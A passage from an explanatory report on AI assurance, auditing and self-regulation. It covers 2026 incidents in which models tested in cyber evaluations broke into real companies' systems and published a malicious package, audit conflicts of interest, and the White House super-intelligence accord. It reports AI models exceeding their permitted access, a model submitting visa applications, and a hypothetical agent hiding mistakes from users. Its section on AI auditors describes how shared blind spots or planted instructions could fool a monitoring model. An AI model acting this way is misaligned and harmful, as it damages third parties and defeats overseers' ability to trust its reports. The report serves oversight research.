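### One vendor, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the four incidents mentioned earlier. In all three, Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest dated from April.

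This time no alert led Anthropic to the breaches. The company had switched off its usual filters and misuse monitoring for the tests, and nobody was watching the test records in real time. Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had not noticed the open connection either. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the day it started looking, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the victims three days after that.

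One outside check did work. Claude had published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run the package, and Claude had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's network. The registry's security system was separate from the test and did not rely on the test's faulty assumption that the machines were offline.

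Irregular had other customers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google had the same problem. These four competing companies each ran safety tests, but all relied on the same supplier. A regulator who didn't know this might have assumed that a mistake at one company would not affect the others.

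### When later detection can offset a harm

How much a missed attack matters depends on what anyone can do afterwards. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages through the three checks with the shared blind spot, and about 50,000 arrive. If each takes five seconds to delete, the 50,000 recipients lose about 70 hours between them. Some of them report the message, the email provider blocks the sender and improves its filter, and fewer messages from the next campaign get through. Late detection is almost as good as early detection here, because each message does little damage and the provider can learn from its mistakes.

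Suppose instead that two groups try to start a pandemic over ten years, and each has the same 5 percent chance of getting past the checks. The chance that at least one gets past them is about 10 percent. Closing an account after a virus is released would not stop it from spreading. Vaccines and hospitals could still save many lives, but improving the filter would help only against later attempts.

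For such a harm, the checks have to work before the irreversible step. That step may come months after the first request to a chatbot, which leaves time to review accounts and screen DNA orders. Such a harm also justifies accepting many more false alarms. An email provider should be reluctant to block messages, because losing one job offer can be worse for a person than having to delete twenty advertisements. But delaying a thousand honest orders for dangerous genetic material by a day could be worthwhile if it stopped one attack.

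Checks are also easier to evaluate when attempts are frequent. The email provider can measure its miss rate every day from readers' complaints. Nobody can measure the miss rate for pandemics that way, and a decade without one would be weak evidence that the checks worked, because if attempts are rare, there would probably have been no pandemic even without the checks.

Many harms fall between these extremes. A stolen password is easy to replace if its owner learns of the theft quickly, but a stolen medical record stays exposed no matter how soon the hospital finds out. An organisation that holds both should put its strictest checks on access to the records.

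### How much recorded harm is deliberate?

Layers designed to stop attackers may do nothing about accidents, so it matters whether attacks or accidents are more common. Hoffmann took a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection based on press reports, and classified how the harm arose, allowing several causes per incident. Most incidents were unintentional, and AI failures (errors, malfunctions or biased results) contributed to 89.

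In another 48 incidents, or 24 percent, the harm appeared deliberate, but Hoffmann could not determine whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm, such as an app for making fake nude images. Hoffmann counts these separately from the clear cases. Deliberate harm therefore probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of the sample, but the share involving misuse of ordinary systems is unknown. The distinction affects the remedy, because a chatbot developer's filters have no effect on a company that builds a harmful app from scratch.

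Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm was only weakly related to how capable a system was. Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people made errors for more than 19 percent of them. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A filter for malicious requests would not have helped, but a good appeals process might have exposed the error much sooner.

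### What evidence of reduced harm would look like

A filter's success rate measures the share of attacks it stops, but not how much harm it prevents, because attackers can try again elsewhere. Stronger evidence would come from comparing outcomes for people with and without a check. A bank could, for example, hold a random half of first-time large transfers for a day. If customers lost money to fraud in 100 of the transfers sent immediately and 60 of an equal number of delayed ones, the delay would appear to prevent about 40 percent of such frauds. The bank would still need to find out whether the criminals had moved to smaller transfers or to other banks.

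No such experiment is possible for pandemics. The nearest substitute is an exercise in which testers with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project try to get past the model's safeguards, the account review and the DNA supplier in turn. This would at least reveal shared blind spots that separate tests miss.

Little evidence of either kind exists for AI assurance. Developers publish attack success rates, numbers of banned accounts and descriptions of operations they interrupted. These show that particular checks stop particular attacks, but not how many victims were spared. Incident records cannot fill the gap, because an AI failure has at least two possible explanations. As Hoffmann points out, existing assurance practices may not work well enough, or the organisation may not have applied them properly. Investigators need to know which checks were running, as OpenAI's technical report explains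 for the Hugging Face breach.

Governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." It is easier to manage for frequent harms, because a government can introduce a check in stages and drop it if losses do not fall.

### Why a fall in reported incidents could mislead

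An incident enters the statistics only if somebody notices, discloses and records it. Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year and half become public, while 150 occur the next year and only a fifth become public. Reports fall from 50 to 30 even though incidents have risen by half.

The 2026 breaches show how large these gaps can be. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that three breaches involving Google's models happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September. Anthropic's earliest breaches, from April, became public at the end of July. A count made on 30 June would have included none of these breaches. Irregular would not tell Martin whether any of its other clients had been affected.

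Press coverage distorts the count further. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current public debate. If a kind of fraud becomes ordinary, journalists may stop reporting it, and the database would then show a decline. Misuse can also move to downloaded models, where no company keeps a log. A rise in reports can be just as misleading if it comes from a more thorough search.

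Incident reports would be easier to interpret if companies also published how much they had searched. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated the same search on similar tests next year, a lower rate would be reasonable evidence of improvement. Without the number of runs reviewed, a drop in incidents could just mean that the company had searched less.

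## Can the assessors be trusted?

A company that publishes how many records it searched is still reporting on itself. The usual remedy is a third-party assessor, which is neither the system's developer nor its customer. But the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor, as operators did under Malta's scheme, and an AI developer also decides what the assessor may see. The resulting assurance can therefore be worthless even if the testing tool works and the assessor is honest.

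### How a good test can mislead

Suppose the chatbot company's filter stops 95 percent of requests for weapons help, and the company wants to advertise 98 percent. It hires five assessors, and each sends 100 well-designed requests. Each assessor has about a 12 percent chance of seeing two or fewer get through by luck, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 47 percent. If that happens, the company can publish a favorable report and withhold the other four.

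The company could also narrow the scope, for instance by asking the assessor to test only single messages in English. The report would then be accurate, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who splits a request into several messages over a week. Or the company could limit access. An assessor with an ordinary user account can't read the logs, inspect the filter's settings or try the model without the filter.

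Brundage and colleagues reviewed third-party assessment of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025 and found that most assessors had no more access than any user. Assessors usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers who shared private information could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers' reports mentioned outside assessors without naming them.

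An assessment's scope limits what it can confirm, even when nobody is hiding anything. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not cover OpenAI's handling of the alerts, so it could not confirm that part of the company's account.

Older industries have had the same trouble. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on excessive self-certification. These cases show that conflicts of interest can do great damage, but they don't show how much removing the conflict would change, which an experiment in India measured.

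### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant science and engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

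Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the rest, which they chose at random:

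1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
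4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table compares what auditors reported with what the backcheckers found. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

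| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the backchecks found that 59 percent did. The reform cut false reports by about four-fifths, though auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit.

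Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the reformed plants. So the difference can't be due to better or more honest firms joining the reform. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more truthfully once they had a reason to.

The plants responded too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

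Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

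The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers warn that two years is a short time, and that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

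They believe every market for third-party audits has this conflict of interest, because in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. AI assessment has the same conflict, but the remedy will only partly carry over. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, or send the same 1,000 requests to the same version of a chatbot. It can't check in the same way a judgement that a safety case is convincing, because two competent experts might honestly disagree.

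### New York's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

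For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a determined job seeker might. They found reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers software only if the software outweighs or overrules the other factors in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't identify the ones that should have and did not.

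The published audits were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

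*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 published audits found by November 2024. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The law does not cover some of that software, so the true rate of compliance is unknown.

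Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide a failure. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software advances 500 of the men and 420 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, so the auditor leaves them out. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.70.

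Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. The city department in charge relies on complaints, but applicants who don't know about the software can't complain about it. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), states that the department had trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that among the same 32 companies, the department found one problem and the comptroller's staff found at least 17.

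### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" covers both a week of sending messages to a chatbot and a year of reading the developer's internal records. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access and method | Confidence it can give | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for the most capable AI |
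| AAL-2 | More private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The auditor takes progressively less for granted and checks more claims directly | At AAL-4, enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Private information could include the model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company might let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

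Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR staff contributed to the paper, as did employees of Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which also test products or AI systems. In arguing for more auditing, these contributors are therefore partly arguing for more of their own work. But Brundage and colleagues judge the field critically, placing its best existing work on the lowest of their four levels.

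The gap between the first two levels is important for misuse. An AAL-1 audit might establish that a filter worked on the version the company supplied. Other questions concern the organisation, such as whether it has enough staff to review flagged accounts or would delay a profitable release because of a bad result. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors currently give such questions little attention.

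An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers change their models, filters and settings so often. Most assessments today are nonetheless done only once. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks in between.

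The levels apply to models whose weights the developer keeps private, and only some of the scheme suits open-weight models.

### Britain starts with the profession

Britain has a large AI assurance industry but little means of judging its quality. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT counted more than 524 firms, with about 12,500 employees and a contribution of £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear, and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, had issued any of the existing AI assurance certificates. The roadmap cites a report that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

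DSIT compared three ways to raise quality. *Professional certification* would test individual assessors. *Process certification* would approve a method, such as a particular kind of bias audit. *Accreditation* would examine a whole firm. DSIT chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Experts still disagree about the best methods, so certifying one now could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

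The roadmap gave the work to a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information developers should give them. DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

A year later, the consortium was still working on all three tasks, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a progress meeting on 28 September. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry advisory group. The clearest outcome was the National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make assurance results comparable. The notice described the fund as just opening for applications, so it was probably running late. Certification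 of individual assessors had not begun.

The evidence from Gujarat suggests this will not be enough. Auditors there had degrees and certificates and could lose their licence, but they still invented readings. Britain's programme could produce more competent assessors, and the map of information could help them get better access, but a certified assessor who depends on a developer for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. DSIT may also be reluctant to impose rules that discourage customers, because it hopes the industry will grow to £18.8 billion by 2035.

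### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is closer to the Gujarat reform. It proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI developers and assign an auditor to each job. A developer could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that reported bad news would not lose the client.

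The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. Gujarat's plants had to join the reform, but a developer that expects a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse. If customers or insurers required the clearinghouse's audits, staying out would become expensive. Otherwise, it might mostly examine companies that were already careful.

Random assignment also has a drawback when expertise is scarce. Few firms can judge both a biological weapons filter and the security of a data centre, and an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such complicated fields might keep the same client for more than a year. The clearinghouse could allow this and still choose the auditor itself.

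Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Going by the Gujarat results, its inspectors should repeat a random sample of tests from every auditor's work, without warning. Reviewing the auditors' paperwork would probably not have exposed the false pollution reports, since a reading just under the limit looks ordinary.

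Assessors need some protection as well. Trying to break a chatbot's safeguards can violate the developer's terms of service, so a tester who finds a serious flaw may be banned or sued. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish research done in good faith. They would limit it to auditors who follow established good practice, because an auditor with complete immunity would have less reason to be careful.

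The cheapest remedy is to publish the limits of each assessment. A standard summary could state who did the assessment, who paid for it, which version was tested, and what the assessor asked to see but did not get. Registering each assessment before it starts would also help. In the invented example, readers would then know that the company had commissioned five reports and published one. Publication lets a customer or a regulator discount a weak report, though it doesn't make the assessor independent.

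### Assessment that protects the right people

An independent and competent assessor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

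These warnings imply that a useful assessment should examine how harm actually comes about. For a hosted chatbot, that includes account reviews and responses to alerts as well as the model's answers. The assessment should also cover common harms such as fraud and fake intimate images, even if rarer catastrophes get more attention.

The third condition, that assessment should protect the public more than the company, is the hardest to meet because companies want audits partly for legal reasons. Brundage and colleagues say a business using an audited system would benefit because it could show a court that it had taken reasonable care. That is fair if the audit was rigorous, but a lax audit gives the business a legal defence without making its customers any safer, whether the business commissioned it to honour a pledge or to obey a law.

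### When AI does the auditing

Human assessors are too few to review everything an AI system does. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 session records in a month, and in 100 of them the agent hid a mistake from its user. A person who reads 200 records at random has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 100. An AI auditor that reads every record and recognises 90 percent of such cases would find about 90. It could also repeat the work after every update, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can.

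Simpler automation is already on sale. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe their company's software for New York's bias audits. They list data reliability among the problems they encountered. Software can calculate an impact ratio in seconds, but it can't recover the sex of applicants who did not state it or make an employer publish the result.

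An AI auditor that resembles the system it examines brings a further problem. Suppose that both run on the same model, that its training has led it to treat one kind of concealment as acceptable, and that 60 of the 100 bad records are of that kind. The auditor will pass all 60, however many times it is run. It will find 36 of the other 40 at the same 90 percent rate. The wide coverage then makes matters worse, because "no such cases in 100,000 records" sounds much more convincing than "none in 200".

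An auditor built on another company's model may have different blind spots, but developers often train on similar data, so this needs testing. The audited agent might also influence the result, since the auditor reads its records, which could contain misleading instructions.

The risk is greatest where nobody else can see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for a developer to share directly. The human auditor would then see only the summary, and if the developer supplied the model that wrote it, the developer would once again be choosing its own assessor.

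Gujarat's backchecks would work here too. People from outside the company could read a random sample of the records that the AI auditor had passed. They could also plant records with known faults to see whether the auditor caught them. A random sample of 300 would probably miss a fault that occurs in one record in 10,000, so the planted records would have to include rare and serious faults, chosen by someone who had no part in building the auditor or the system it audits.

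## What can assurance achieve under industry self-regulation?

An assessor can show that a company broke a promise only if the promise was precise enough to check. Under self-regulation, the company writes its own promises and decides how much risk to accept, which tests to run and how much of the results to publish. No regulator has to approve those choices, though insurers, investors and customers can make bad ones expensive.

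### Promises that outsiders can check

Most leading developers set out their promises in a safety framework, a public document that ties a model's test results to what the company will do about them. The company sets a threshold, such as the ability to meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards before release and reports what it found. The practice spread after May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

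Whether anyone can hold a company to its framework depends on how the framework is worded. Suppose the chatbot company promises to "test its filter rigorously before major releases". It can hardly break that promise, because the company decides what counts as rigorous and which releases are major.

Suppose instead the company promises to give a named outside firm 20 working days to test the exact version it plans to release. It also promises to delay the release if the filter stops fewer than 95 of every 100 requests for weapons help, and that the firm will publish the score either way. A journalist could then check whether the firm got its 20 days and whether the score appeared. Attestation could show that the public is using the tested version. The company could still rewrite the promise just before a bad result came out, so it would also have to announce any change well before the release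 it affects.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names five chief executives who signed: Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed.

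webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, though under a different title. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
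2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

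Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had controls like those in the first layer, and that these did not always work, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example. An internal team assigned to follow up alerts might have stopped the tests involved weeks earlier, so the second layer at least addresses a real failure.

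### From September's promises to December's dates

The original accord had no timetable. Its follow-up fell to a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force first acted after an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications. It told companies to report and correct any rogue behaviour immediately.

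The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days (until about 12 February 2027) to settle how the government should handle the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". One of the leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

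On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. The table follows the White House statement, as set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
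| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does so to the extent that outsiders can now tell whether a company has missed a deadline.

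### What the accord leaves open

Nobody has defined who may act as an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also lacks the random assignment and backchecks that worked in Gujarat.

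Audits also have no required end date. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the findings in June without missing a deadline. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the controls are meant to monitor models' behaviour in "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

The auditors are to check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the companies will write the minimum standards for those controls themselves, and have until a month after hiring the auditors to do so. If a company intends its filter to stop 80 percent of weapons requests and the auditor measures 81 percent, the filter is operating as intended. Malta's auditors had the same limitation.

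The accord gives nobody an explicit power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company can release a model today and promise to fix a fault next month. The auditor reports to that committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the report. A breach carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. The White House described the measures as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet. The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group.

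### Government testing by invitation

Governments can test models with their own testers, who do not depend on the developer for fees but still need it to grant access. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review window in which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

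Thirty days is short for the work involved. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so two full 30-day windows would have overlapped. If six companies each released a model every two months, with 30 days of testing for each, the testers would be working on about three models at any time. Without enough specialists to test all three properly, the reviews would become superficial.

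The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. The arrangement has led to security fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found an attack that could take over computers ChatGPT Agent was using and that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

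Britain's AISI also relies on developers' goodwill. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most leading developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Access has improved since then, and AISI's pre-release tests now supply some of the best public evidence on test awareness. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can still send the model late, send an earlier version or decline testing altogether. Bills to make such testing compulsory would change that.

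### Insurers, investors and buyers

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether safeguards work. Suppose a company sells a customer-service agent that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If certification halves the chance, an insurer can cut the annual premium by up to $100,000, so a certificate that costs $60,000 pays for itself.

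The startup AIUC is trying to build this market. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. Deutscher reports that several prominent AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives contributed to it. AIUC and the American accountants' body, the AICPA, have since combined AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data. Desai says the combined offering includes retesting every quarter, which suits products that change often.

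Evidence of uptake is still thin. Early holders of the certificate include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and the automation company UiPath. The 250 executives show that large buyers are interested, but a better measure would be how many refuse to buy an uncertified agent. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

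Insurance also works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million and a weapon built with a chatbot's help would cause $10 billion in damage. The insurer would bear 0.5 percent of the loss, so any discount it offered for a better safeguard would reflect only a tiny part of the harm the safeguard could prevent.

Buyers also have little reason to demand assurance against misuse that harms other people. A company that buys a coding agent will want proof that the agent won't delete its files. A small firm that buys a writing assistant loses nothing when another customer uses the same product to send a thousand false payment letters. Private pressure is therefore likely to do more about dangerous operation, which often harms the customer, than about misuse, which mostly harms strangers.

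Unusually blunt warnings to investors do not seem to have reduced the funding available to AI companies so far. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI said it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

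### The argument for letting companies lead

Supporters of the accord can point to how quickly it was drafted and signed. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then drafted a text and circulated it. The president signed it the following week. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duty to mark AI output took effect in August 2026.

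The administration prefers self-regulation on principle. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang gave a commercial reason, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned."

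The better argument for self-regulation is that the companies know their systems far better than any official does, and some evidence exists only in their records. No regulator could have found Anthropic's three break-ins without the company's test records.

Voluntary standards can also change with the technology, whereas a law could lock in the wrong method for years. The accord names no test, which avoids that danger but also means that companies have no specific test to fail.

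### The argument against

A company that delays a release for safety bears the cost alone and may lose customers to a rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to be bound alone while competitors pressed ahead.

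These actions are stronger evidence than a critic's prediction because the companies involved say they take the risks seriously. Basu adds that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other organisations' systems.

Companies can also choose what to disclose. Google confirmed its May breaches in September. The task force's warning about delayed notification suggests that officials also doubted companies would report promptly without pressure, even though their administration favours self-policing.

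Some important companies did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, even though Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch. No developer outside the United States signed either. This matters because misuse moves to wherever it is easiest, as when the virologists' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude refused.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and so did Amodei, who has argued for slowing development. If even the accord's author considers it a first step, the disagreement is mostly about what should follow and whether companies will accept anything more demanding.

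### What happened to earlier promises

Starting in 2023, 16 companies made eight similar commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over 50 percent. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not disclose, but anyone relying on the commitment cannot tell which ones.

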